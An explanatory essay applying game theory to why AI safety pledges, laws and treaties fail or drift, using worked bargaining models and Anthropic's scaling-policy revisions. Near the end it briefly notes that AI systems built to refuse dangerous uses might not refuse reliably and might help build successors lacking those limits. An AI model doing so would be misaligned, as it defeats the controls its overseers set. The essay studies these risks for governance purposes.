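# Commitment problems in multilateral AI safety agreements that are revised over time

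## What a commitment problem is and why AI agreements have one

AI safety agreements are promises that AI companies and governments make about how they will build, test and release AI systems. They include treaties and joint statements between states, laws, and pledges that individual companies publish. The people who write them usually expect to revise them, because AI changes quickly and so does who builds it. This makes it hard to know how much to rely on a promise, since whoever made it may later have less reason to keep it than they had to make it.

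In its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and set security and release measures for each level. It committed to pause training more capable models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to put the matching measures in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described this pause as perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

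On the day of publication, the pledge required little of Anthropic because its current model was below the level at which the demanding measures began. Anthropic expected those measures to start to bind within a year or two. If that happens when a large model is half trained, the safeguards are not ready, and a rival is about to release something better, a pause would mean losing customers and a research lead. Anthropic would already have most of the pledge's benefits, such as public trust and perhaps some restraint from rivals. It anticipated part of this problem and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But its board could still amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board, and the company could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling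 recklessly.

### Three reasons why deals fail

A commitment problem exists when a deal that would benefit all parties fails because at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once circumstances change. Much of the theory comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides lose something by fighting, so that some settlement should exist that both prefer. He found two answers convincing. The first is that leaders may hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, and have reason to bluff about it. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see the better bargain but at least one would have an incentive to renege on it.

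A small model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) helps to separate these. States A and B divide a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than 1, so some division always leaves both better off than war. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting but would get 0.5 from an even split.

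Now suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 in a few years. A will then be able to get 0.72 by fighting, so it will not settle for half, even if it promised to. B can foresee this and, if it cares enough about the later years, may prefer to fight while the odds are even. They may fight even though neither side lacks information, because A has no way to bind its stronger future self. Powell finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind several kinds of war, and a sudden lead in AI could plausibly be such a shift.

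History gives some support for keeping the two explanations apart. Powell reports that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. By then the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve rather well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they keep fighting. But real cases can involve both causes. In Powell's account of the 1930s, uncertainty about Hitler's aims shaped British policy for years, and war came only once Britain was fairly sure that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy.

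Coordination failures also differ from commitment problems. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev 2005) puts coordination problems at the cooperative end of a scale that runs to pure conflict. For example, several AI companies might all be glad to report incidents in a common format and not care much which one. They need somebody to pick a format, and after that no company gains by using another.

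Better testing can settle a dispute about whether a model is dangerous, and a published standard can fix a coordination failure, but a commitment problem can remain after both. It is often hard for outsiders to tell which problem is present, because a company that wants to leave a pause has a strong incentive to dispute the test results.

### Time inconsistency and the value of fewer options

Economists found a related problem within a single government. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker who picks the best action at every moment can end up worse off than one who follows a fixed rule. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and would refuse to pay for dams there if refusing kept people away. Once the houses are built, paying for the dams becomes its best choice. People know this, so they build the houses and the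 government pays for the dams.

The two-period version of the argument is short. Citizens make choices x₁ and x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and everyone agrees on the objective S that the government should maximise. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how citizens respond to policy. Citizens look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. By period 2 they have already chosen x₁, and a government that optimises afresh picks π₂ so that

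∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan as seen from the start has one more term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

This term captures the effect of later policy on earlier choices. A government deciding in period 2 drops it, because it cannot change what happened in period 1. Unless the term is zero, the government no longer wants to carry out the plan that was best at the start, a problem called time inconsistency.

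The result holds even when everyone agrees on goals and no one is short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott attribute it to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect what people expected earlier. In the case of the AI pledge, π₂ is the pause, and x₁ is whatever others did because they expected it, such as a rival matching the pledge or a legislature postponing a law. They have already done those things when the pause falls due. A company can therefore break its promise with the same values and foresight it had when it made it, so a broken promise is weak evidence that the promise was insincere.

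If the freedom to act differently later causes the trouble, a party may gain by giving some of it up. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled realizing in graduate school that power over an adversary can come from the power to bind oneself, as when an army burns the bridges behind it and so cannot retreat. The Nobel Prize press release on his work describes a party that strengthens its position by "overtly worsening its own options". The adversary has to know about the change, because an enemy who does not know that the bridges are gone has no reason to act differently. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, a board member wrote of moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase refers to the story of Odysseus and the Sirens. Odysseus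 ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked for release, but Anthropic's board had kept the power to release the company from its pledge.

Self-binding can do harm. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, which discusses how future AI systems might bind themselves, Leskelä points out that credible commitments stabilise deals that benefit everyone but also make threats more effective. The same holds for companies and states; for example, a state that can credibly promise restraint can probably also make credible threats of retaliation.

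### The tools for judging an agreement

The **prisoner's dilemma** is the standard model of a promise that each side wants the other to keep. Two AI developers, A and B, have each promised not to release any model that lacks safeguards, and each chooses whether to keep its promise. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
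| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by breaking the agreement whether B keeps it (5 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both break it and get 1, though both would have gotten 3 by keeping it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

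An **equilibrium** is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In the table, only "both break" is an equilibrium. But if each developer feared an unsafe race so much that breaking alone was worth 2 instead of 5, "both keep" would be one too, and each developer would mainly need reassurance that the other would keep the agreement. People who disagree about whether AI companies can restrain themselves often disagree about the payoff from breaking alone.

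The **discount factor** is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party puts on a payoff one period ahead relative to the same payoff now. It matters because most parties meet again. Suppose A gains 2 by breaking the agreement today (5 instead of 3), but B then never cooperates again, so A loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). With a discount factor of 0.9, those later losses are worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18 today, and A keeps the agreement. With a factor of 0.3, they are worth about 0.86, and A breaks it. Impatience lowers the factor, and so does the belief that the game may soon end, for instance because the next model could decide the race. The Nobel Prize website describes repeated games as the common framework for studying long-run cooperation, including environmental agreements between countries. An agreement is self-enforcing when the parties keep it for reasons like these,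 with no outside authority to compel them.

The **default** is the rule that applies if the next negotiation ends without agreement. Suppose two companies agree to test their models every three months and to renegotiate in two years. If the agreement lapses when the talks fail, the default is no testing, and the company that dislikes testing can get its way by refusing to agree. If the old terms stay in force until the parties replace them (an endogenous default), the other company can keep the testing in place by refusing to agree. Both companies will also bargain harder over the original terms in this case, because those terms may bind them for longer than two years.

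### Company pledges, laws and agreements between states

Who can change an agreement, and who can punish a breach, depends on what kind of agreement it is.

| Kind | Who can change it | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company itself, usually through its board | Staff, customers, investors and rivals, by leaving or withdrawing trust |
| Domestic or regional law | The legislature, or a regulator to which it has delegated the power | Regulators and courts |
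| Agreement between states | The states that joined it, usually by consent; a state may also leave | The other states, by withdrawing cooperation or imposing costs of their own |

The contrast between the last two rows comes from Fearon. A central government can threaten reprisals inside a well-ordered state, but no agency can credibly do so between states. A company pledge falls between these cases because courts exist, but they may have nothing to enforce until a law or contract incorporates the pledge. This does happen. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

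Under a law, the legislature decides whether to loosen the rules, not the company. This is an improvement, but a legislature can face the flood-plain problem too. Once an AI industry has become part of a country's economy, lawmakers may no longer want to enforce the original rule.

### Two forms of policy drift

Policy drift occurs when an agreement's effect moves away from its original aim. It can happen by revision, when the parties change the text, or by inaction, when they leave the text alone while AI changes. Political scientists such as Jacob Hacker first used the term for drift by inaction, in work on American social policy, where programmes stayed much the same while the risks people faced changed.

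Revision is the easier form to see. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The number of versions does not show which way a policy has moved, and even a single change can be hard to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That change looks like drift if the original aim was early warning, but perhaps not if the aim was reliable warning.

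Drift by inaction leaves no record, because the text stays the same. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same dangerous abilities with less computing power, so the law covers fewer of the models it was meant for. Anthropic tried to guard against this in 2023 by tying its tests to "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in technique. Making a text hard to amend reduces drift by revision but leaves it more exposed to drift by inaction.

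### What to ask of an agreement

Someone judging whether an AI safety agreement will hold has four questions to answer, and the order matters.

1. Will each party still want to comply after circumstances change, given how the others would respond to a breach? Where no authority can compel compliance, a "no" here usually sinks the agreement, however good its wording.
2. What applies if the next talks fail? Parties that want to comply today will still renegotiate, and the default determines which of them can afford to walk out.
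3. Who can change the rules, and whose consent do they need? A favourable default protects nobody if one party can rewrite it alone.
4. If a party breaks the agreement in secret, can the others find out and respond before they lose their position? The answer to the first question took their response for granted.

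## Testing whether each party will want to keep its promise

An agreement stops being self-enforcing if a party could profit from cheating for long enough before the others notice. It can also break down if one party is about to grow much stronger than the others, even when nobody can cheat undetected. A short calculation for each case gives a rough estimate of how long a delay in detection, or how large a shift in power, an agreement can survive.

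### How long a breach can stay hidden

Developers A and B from the earlier example have promised not to release models that lack safeguards. Let T be a developer's payoff per period from cheating while the other keeps its promise (5), C its payoff when both cooperate (3), and R its payoff when both race (1). In that example, B reacted to A's breach after one period, but B could easily take longer, for instance if A claims to have safeguards that it never built. Suppose B notices after k periods and then never cooperates again. A gets T for those k periods and R in every period after that.

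A payoff of x in every period, starting today, is worth x/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Keeping the promise is therefore worth C/(1 − δ) to A, and cheating is worth

[T(1 − δᵏ) + Rδᵏ]/(1 − δ).

A does at least as well by keeping its promise if C ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Rδᵏ, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, δ⁶ is about 0.53 and δ⁷ about 0.48. So A keeps its promise if B would notice cheating within six periods, and cheats if B would take longer.

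The race might also have a 5% chance each period of ending for good, perhaps because someone gains a lead that nobody can close or a government takes over the field. B could no longer punish anyone after that, so A has to multiply its discount factor by the 95% chance that the race continues, which gives 0.855. Since 0.855⁴ is about 0.53 and 0.855⁵ is about 0.46, the limit falls to four periods.

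The payoffs are invented, so the exact limits mean little, but it is worth seeing which way each change pushes them.

| Situation | Longest delay at which A still keeps its promise |
|---|---|
| T = 5, C = 3, R = 1, discount factor 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 5% chance each period that the race ends | 4 periods |
| Cheating pays more (T = 9) | 2 periods |
| Cheating pays more and the race may end | 1 period |
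| Racing is worse for everyone (R = −3) | 13 periods |

In the last row, a more dangerous race makes the agreement easier to keep because A has more to lose when B stops cooperating. This only works if A believes the race is dangerous, so evidence about the risks of racing can strengthen an agreement even if its terms stay the same.

The condition has to hold for each party separately, including the one with the least reason to keep the agreement. A company that may run out of money within the year might have a discount factor of 0.7. With the original payoffs, that company would cheat if it could go unnoticed for two periods, however patient its rivals are.

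### Punishments that neither side wants to carry out

The calculation assumed that B would race forever after catching A. But racing gives B only 1 per period, and both would get 3 if they went back to cooperating. Once caught, A can propose that they cooperate again, and B would gain by accepting. If A expects this, the threat of racing does not deter it.

Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would not all prefer to drop a punishment when it comes due. Endless racing fails this requirement because it also hurts the punisher. A punishment works better if B would rather carry it out than drop it. For example, if A breaches the agreement, A could have to follow the rules for a while as B is free to ignore them, before both return to cooperation. During that time B gets 5 per period and A gets 0, so B has no reason to end the punishment early.

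If B notices a breach after one period, one period of penance is enough to deter it. A gets 5 from the breach and then 0 during the penance, for a total of 5. Keeping its promise would have earned A 3 in each period, worth 5.7 after discounting. If B needs six periods to notice, the penance has to last nine periods. A would still accept it, because nine periods of penance followed by cooperation are worth about 11.6 to A today, while racing forever is worth 10.

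In an AI agreement, this penance would be a bad idea because B's reward is permission to release models without safeguards, and the public would bear much of the risk. It would be better for the party that broke its promise to forfeit something the others want, such as money or computing power. The others would then have a reason to collect it, and the punishment wouldn't require anyone to build anything dangerous.

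### When one party expects to grow weaker

So far the payoffs have been the same in every period. The shifting-power problem from the study of war arises when they change. The version here follows Fearon's model of preventive war, which Powell (2006) later generalised.

Two parties share a flow of benefits worth 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole flow is worth 10 today. One party is in decline and can force a contest by giving up 1 unit of benefit. The winner takes the entire flow from then on. The declining party would win with probability 0.70 now, so the contest is worth 0.70 × 10 − 1 = 6 to it. From the next period on, its chance of winning will be lower, at p′.

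The rising party would like to buy it off. The most it can hand over today is the whole of today's flow, which is 1. It can promise anything it likes about later periods, but once it is stronger it will give only enough to prevent a contest at that point, which is 10p′ − 1. The best offer that the declining party can believe is therefore worth

1 + 0.9 × (10p′ − 1) = 0.1 + 9p′.

This is less than 6 whenever p′ is below about 0.656. A fall from 70% to 65% is enough to rule out every deal, although the contest wastes resources and both parties know it. With discount factor δ, cost c and current chance p, no offer works if

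p/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[p′/(1 − δ) − c].

The result depends heavily on which party has more bargaining power in later talks. The figure of 0.656 assumes that the rising party makes the later offers and concedes as little as it can. Powell lets the declining party make them, so the rising party keeps only what it could have secured by a contest of its own. If a contest would also reduce the rising party's payoff by 1, the declining party can expect 10p′ + 1 from the next period on, and deals fail only if p′ is below about 0.456. The agreement can then survive a fall of 24 percentage points instead of only four. So it matters a great deal what applies if later talks fail, and whose consent a change needs.

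Making the contest more destructive does little to keep the peace if the rising party makes the later offers. Doubling the cost to 2 then lowers the threshold only from 0.656 to 0.644, because the declining party becomes more reluctant to fight both now and later, and the rising party can take advantage of its later reluctance. In Powell's version, the same change lowers the threshold from 0.456 to 0.244.

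Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period is larger than the surplus the parties save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its total size. If the declining party's chance of winning a fight falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in a single period, no deal is possible when the rising party makes the later offers. If the same drop is spread evenly over five periods, at 0.04 per period, the rising party can compensate the declining party at every step.

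### What the contest would be in AI

For an AI company, the contest would usually be a race. A company that is ahead today but expects to fall behind might leave a safety agreement and put all its resources into its next model while it still has a good chance of winning. A state could do the same, or it could take preventive action, such as sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike on a rival's data centres. A first-mover advantage can have the same effect as a long-term decline. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) account of Powell's argument, a state that does not move first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power.

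People who apply this theory to AI disagree about how worried to be. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Other analysts think preventive war over AI is unlikely. Part of the disagreement is about what a contest would achieve. The model assumes that a contest settles everything permanently, but sabotage might only delay a rival by a year, after which both sides would face the same problem with less trust. A contest would then be worth less than 6 in the example, which leaves more room for a deal.

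The rising party has good reason to want a deal. Monteiro and Debs point out in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that rising states in Fearon's and Powell's models prefer peace because it gives their power time to grow. A state that expects to lead in AI should therefore be willing to make concessions to reassure the others, but it will have difficulty finding concessions that they will believe.

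### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

In the example where the declining party's chance falls to 0.50, it will accept peace only if its future from the next period on is worth at least 5.56. By then it could get only 4 from a contest, so the leader would have to credibly promise the declining party about 1.56 more than the leader will later need to give.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. It considers a future in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the country could get its way across all forms of power indefinitely. Rivals might attack first, fearing that the United States would use this advantage to threaten their survival. Restraint here means that the United States decides not to pose such a threat even if it could.

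They sort the possible signals of restraint by when the state pays for them and whether the cost depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the state pays | Can it restrain a state that wants to dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost, such as spending resources now | Now, whatever it does later | No |
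| Installment cost, such as years of upkeep on a foreign base | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as assets in escrow | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Yes, if the amount at stake is at least as large as the gain from domination |

Sunk costs do not distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one here, although an expensive gesture is usually informative because only a sincere party would pay for it. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it plans to dominate everyone afterwards, so it will pay whatever the restrained state pays. Once it has the advantage, the money it spent earlier does not affect whether it keeps its promise.

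A penalty can deter a party from breaking its promise, but it has to be very large. A president who breaks a public promise to a foreign adversary may face few consequences at home, and a state with a decisive advantage may not care much what other states think. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In their type shift problem, a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind as domination becomes achievable. In their model, a rival refrains from preventive conflict only if the probability of such a change is at most c/V, where c is the rival's loss from the conflict and V is its loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict, the rival tolerates at most a 10% chance of such a change.

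Patell and Guest's proposals for the near future are modest. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. The Defense Department could stop using the special status that lets it limit what it reports to Congress about its most secret programmes, at least for weapons derived from AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. That requirement would need careful drafting, because one earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as an operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an attack with AI-derived weapons might not meet either condition. Patell and Guest expect each measure to be weak alone and hope that several together would be enough.

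The more powerful mechanisms are speculative, as their proponents acknowledge. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that it would lose them if it broke its promise. This avoids having to choose a date to return the deposit, after which the United States would have less reason to keep its promise. But an amount that seems huge today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and a sufficiently powerful state might take the chips back. Another idea is to disable key American systems automatically after a first strike. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-performance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

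A state could also try to make domination impossible by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Even if someone did, the systems might produce ordinary research that others turn into weapons, or help build successors without the same limits.

The case for restraint is stronger if rivals are unsure what will happen. Patell and Guest stress that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it to destroy anyone. In the shifting-power example, no deal is possible if the declining party is certain that its chance of winning will drop from 0.70 to 0.50. If it thinks this drop is only 20% likely and otherwise expects no change, its expected chance is 0.66, just above the 0.656 threshold for a deal. Weak reassurance may therefore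 be enough for a rival close to that threshold, but it would do little for one that feels sure it will lose power.

### Voluntary pledges with penalties attached

Companies can sign contracts with penalties, although they cannot deposit a national chip supply. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when AI developers can choose whether to accept such penalties.

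In the model, two developers race over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. In each round they also share market income of 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays 1 a round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and, in the main example, moves at speed 1.5. An unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The model shows which behaviour spreads in a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

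Without pledges or penalties, safe behaviour spreads if the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, unsafe behaviour spreads, and the developers as a group do better that way because they reach the prize sooner. Between these thresholds, unsafe behaviour still spreads, even though they would all be better off safe. Penalising all unsafe behaviour can help in this middle range, but if the penalty is effective and whoever imposes it loses little by doing so, it also suppresses risk-taking where the risk is low.

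The researchers then let developers make a pledge before they race. It takes effect only if both sign, and only a signatory can be punished for unsafe behaviour. The punishment slows the breaker down, and in one version of the model it also slows the developer that imposes it. Five strategies compete:

- sign, behave safely and punish a partner that breaks its pledge;
- sign and behave safely, but leave the punishing to others;
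- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign and behave unsafely;
- refuse to sign and behave safely anyway.

When the risk is low, most developers refuse to sign and race openly. In the lower part of the middle range, signatories that punish cheats become the most common, and at higher risks most developers act safely without a pledge. Compared with penalties for everyone, the pledges avoid needless restrictions at low risk. They also reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle range when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat. The pattern is similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

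The signatories succeed partly because they behave safely only towards other signatories. They behave unsafely towards a developer that refuses to sign, so it gains no advantage by staying out. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was different because the company made it without waiting for anyone else to sign.

Han and colleagues say that their result depends on sanctions, and they distinguish their scheme from unenforced voluntary codes. If the punishment is inefficient, some developers sign and cheat. The model leaves out the renegotiation problem, since a developer with the punishing strategy always punishes, even when doing so slows its own development. In reality, it might accept an apology to avoid slowing down. An outside institution that loses nothing by punishing would not have that reason to forgive, but it would need authority over every signatory, which is hard to arrange when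 they are in different countries.

Another limitation is that, in the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A serious AI accident could harm millions of people who have no stake in the race, so the range in which unsafe development is best for everyone would be smaller than the model implies, and might not exist.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

All of these arguments become more worrying if a lead in AI is decisive. The prize in Han and colleagues' model works out at 100 a round, compared with market income of 4, and the winner of the contest in the shifting-power model keeps everything forever. A company whose rivals catch up within months wins far less, and they can still punish it because it has to deal with them afterwards. Patell and Guest doubt that even a state could turn an AI lead into lasting dominance, because limiting its adversaries' retaliation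 to a tolerable level would be technically very demanding. But governments act on what they believe, and they may not distinguish between a company's lead and its country's. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power.

We also don't know whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would keep the agreement once it was sure the other would too, they are in a stag hunt. Han and colleagues' payoffs produce either game, depending on the risk of disaster. The table shows one developer's expected payoff per round.

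| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 0.6 | 76.2 | 38.5 |
| 70% | 51 | 0.6 | 45.7 | 23.1 |

At a risk of 50%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70% it is a stag hunt, because a developer with a safe rival does best by being safe too (a payoff of 51 against 45.7). The switch comes at a risk of about 67%. Even at 70%, though, a developer does so badly as the only safe one that it needs to be about 81% sure its rival will be safe before it will choose to be safe itself. This explains why unsafe behaviour still spreads in the model at risks between 67% and 78%. In that range, an inspection that shows each developer that the other is safe could be enough to keep both safe without any penalty.

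Someone designing an agreement will usually not know whether a party would keep its promise if the others kept theirs. Asking is not much help, because a company that intends to cheat has every reason to say that it would. Fearon makes a similar point about states: an announcement reveals nothing about a state's resolve if the state loses nothing by making it and every state would make the same one. It therefore seems sensible to include penalties even where reassurance might be enough. A party that wants to cooperate loses little by accepting them, provided that the others cannot easily frame it for a breach.

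The last assumption is that the parties can see a breach. Han and colleagues let a developer punish what its partner did in the previous round, so every breach is visible by the next round. How realistic this is depends on the promise. If a company promises not to release a certain kind of model, its rivals will know about a breach on the day of the release. If it promises not to train one, they may find out only much later. A state that wants proof that no dangerous system exists has a harder task still, because it must check the systems it knows about and also rule out secret ones. Patell and Guest think this could require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. The same parties might therefore keep a rule about releases, where k is close to 1, and break a rule about training, where k could be seven or more.

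## Predicting drift when the last agreement stays in force

Parties that intend to keep an agreement may still refuse to update it. Suppose two governments have agreed on light testing rules for AI models, which stay in force until both agree to replace them. After a serious accident, both want stricter rules. The more cautious government would keep the stricter rules permanently. The other expects to want the light rules back in a year or two, but the cautious government could veto that change. So the second government may refuse the stricter rules now, even though it would be better off with them this year.

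Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, worked out how far this reasoning can go, using examples mainly from legislatures. In a recession, fiscal conservatives may agree that the government should spend more and still vote against it, because they expect liberals to block a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. It is common for the last agreement to stay in force until it is replaced. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in a later version of the same paper, note that more than half of the US federal budget continues from year to year unless Congress changes it, and that past agreements also set the default in trade treaties such as those of the World Trade Organization. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, 2022) surveys the theory of this arrangement. Dziuda and Loeper's model is more useful for AI than most earlier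 ones because it lets the parties' preferences change.

### Why a party votes against its current interest

In the basic model, two parties choose between a strict rule and a lax one, over and over. Each period has four steps.

1. The rule from the previous period is still in force.
2. Circumstances change, and each party learns how much it now prefers the strict rule to the lax one. Call this amount θ. It is negative if the party prefers the lax rule.
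3. Both parties vote. If they vote for the same rule, that rule applies. If not, the old one stays.
4. The rule that applies determines what each party gets this period, and it becomes the default for the next.

A party that cared only about the present would vote for the strict rule whenever θ was above zero. But the vote also affects the next default. Let V(strict) and V(lax) be what the future is worth to the party if the next period begins with the strict or the lax rule in force. With discount factor δ, the party votes for the strict rule if

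θ + δV(strict) > δV(lax),

which means that θ has to be above a threshold c = δ[V(lax) − V(strict)]. A party with a positive threshold wants the lax rule as its next default, and it votes for the strict rule only if the immediate gain is larger than c.

The next default matters only if the parties vote differently next time. If they vote the same way, they get the rule they both chose, whatever the default was. A party's threshold therefore depends on what it expects to want when the two of them disagree, and what it wants on average is beside the point. Let t be the number of periods left, including the current one. In the last period there is no future to protect, so c₁ = 0 for both parties. For earlier periods,

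cₜ₊₁ = δ × (chance that the parties disagree in period t) × (average of cₜ − θ when they disagree).

In words, a party works out how strongly it will want the lax rule when the two vote differently, multiplies this by how often that will happen, and discounts the result by one period. The cₜ appears on the right-hand side because next period's rule will be the default for the period after that.

The bias reinforces itself because the chance of disagreement depends on both parties' thresholds. If each party defends its preferred default more stubbornly, they disagree more often, which makes the default matter more.

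Dziuda and Loeper give a numerical example in which both parties prefer the same rule on average, one strongly (an average θ of 1) and the other very weakly (0.01). A common shock with a standard deviation of 1 moves both parties' preferences, and the discount factor is 0.95. Their interests differ 34% of the time, but they vote differently 77% of the time. The party with the weaker preference tends to vote against the rule it slightly favours because, whenever their interests differ, it is the one that wants the other rule. If its average preference is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the thresholds in the example imply that the parties vote differently only about 38% of the time. Because such a small change in preferences has a very large effect, gridlock in a real agreement probably can't be forecast precisely.

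### A worked example

This simpler example uses invented numbers. The strict rule is worth s + b more than the lax rule to a cautious government, and s − b more to a permissive one. The shock s represents news that affects both governments alike, such as an accident (which raises s) or an expensive false alarm (which lowers it). It is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The number b is each government's distance from the midpoint between them.

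If both governments voted according to their current interests, they would disagree when s was between −b and b, which has a probability of b. But the permissive government insists on a gain of at least x before it votes for the strict rule, and the cautious government puts up with a loss of up to x to keep it. They now disagree whenever s is between −(b + x) and b + x, with a probability of b + x. Since s averages zero on those occasions, the permissive government's average θ is −b, and once x has settled down the recursion becomes

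x = δ(b + x)².

With δ = 0.9 and b = 0.25, x is about 0.13, so the governments disagree about 38% of the time instead of 25%. The chance of disagreement is 25% in the last period and 31% in the period before it. Going further back, it rises to 33%, 35% and 36%, and levels off at 38%.

Suppose an accident raises s to 0.3. The strict rule is then worth 0.55 to the cautious government and 0.05 to the permissive one, so both would gain from it. But 0.05 is less than 0.13, so the permissive government votes no, and if the lax rule is in force, it stays. If the rule lapsed after every period, as under an automatic sunset clause, the permissive government would have no reason to refuse.

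With b = 0.30, the equation has no solution. The chance of disagreement is 30% in the last period, 38% in the one before, 61% with ten periods left, and 100% with 18 or more left. With 18 or more periods left, each government votes for its favourite rule whatever happens, even though their interests align 70% of the time.

| Chance that the governments' interests differ | They vote differently (δ = 0.5) | They vote differently (δ = 0.9) |
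|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 20% | 23% | 26% |
| 25% | 29% | 38% |
| 27% | 32% | 46% |
| 30% | 37% | 100% |

Patience helps parties to keep an agreement, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it also makes them less willing to revise it.

The sudden jump to 100% occurs partly because the shock's size is limited. In Dziuda and Loeper's own model, shocks can be of any size, so a large enough one will always bring the parties into agreement, and gridlock becomes complete only as δ approaches 1. In one of their examples, this happens even though the parties' interests agree 64% of the time. The published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), shows that under certain conditions, gridlock can occur even between parties with arbitrarily similar preferences, if they are patient enough.

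Disagreement also depends on expectations, since a government that expects the other to defend its favourite default no matter what has good reason to do the same. If there is no last period, the case with b = 0.25 has two other equilibria, one with disagreement 73% of the time and one with complete gridlock. Dziuda and Loeper focus on the equilibrium with the least bias because both parties do best in it and because working backwards from a last period leads to it. The figure of 38% is therefore the most optimistic of the three predictions, and two governments with a history of blocking each other might do much worse.

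Gridlock can be so harmful that each side would do better to let the other decide alone, as Dziuda and Loeper also found in some cases. With b = 0.30, a cautious government that has the strict rule locked in gets 0.30 per period on average. If the permissive government made every decision, it would choose the strict rule only when s was above 0.3. The cautious government would then get about 0.33, because the strict rule would apply when it was most valuable and not when it was a burden. Similarly, the permissive government would get about 0.03 if the cautious government made every decision, compared with 0 if the lax rule were locked in. However, few governments would give a rival that much power over AI.

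### Agreements with many parties

Changing an agreement with many members usually requires some number of them to consent. Dziuda and Loeper order the parties from most permissive to most cautious and assume that the same shock affects them all. Two parties then decide every outcome: the last one whose vote is needed for the strict rule and the last one whose vote is needed for the lax rule.

In an example with five governments, the strict rule is worth s − 0.5, s − 0.25, s, s + 0.25 and s + 0.5 to them, respectively. With δ = 0.9, the results depend heavily on how many of the governments must agree.
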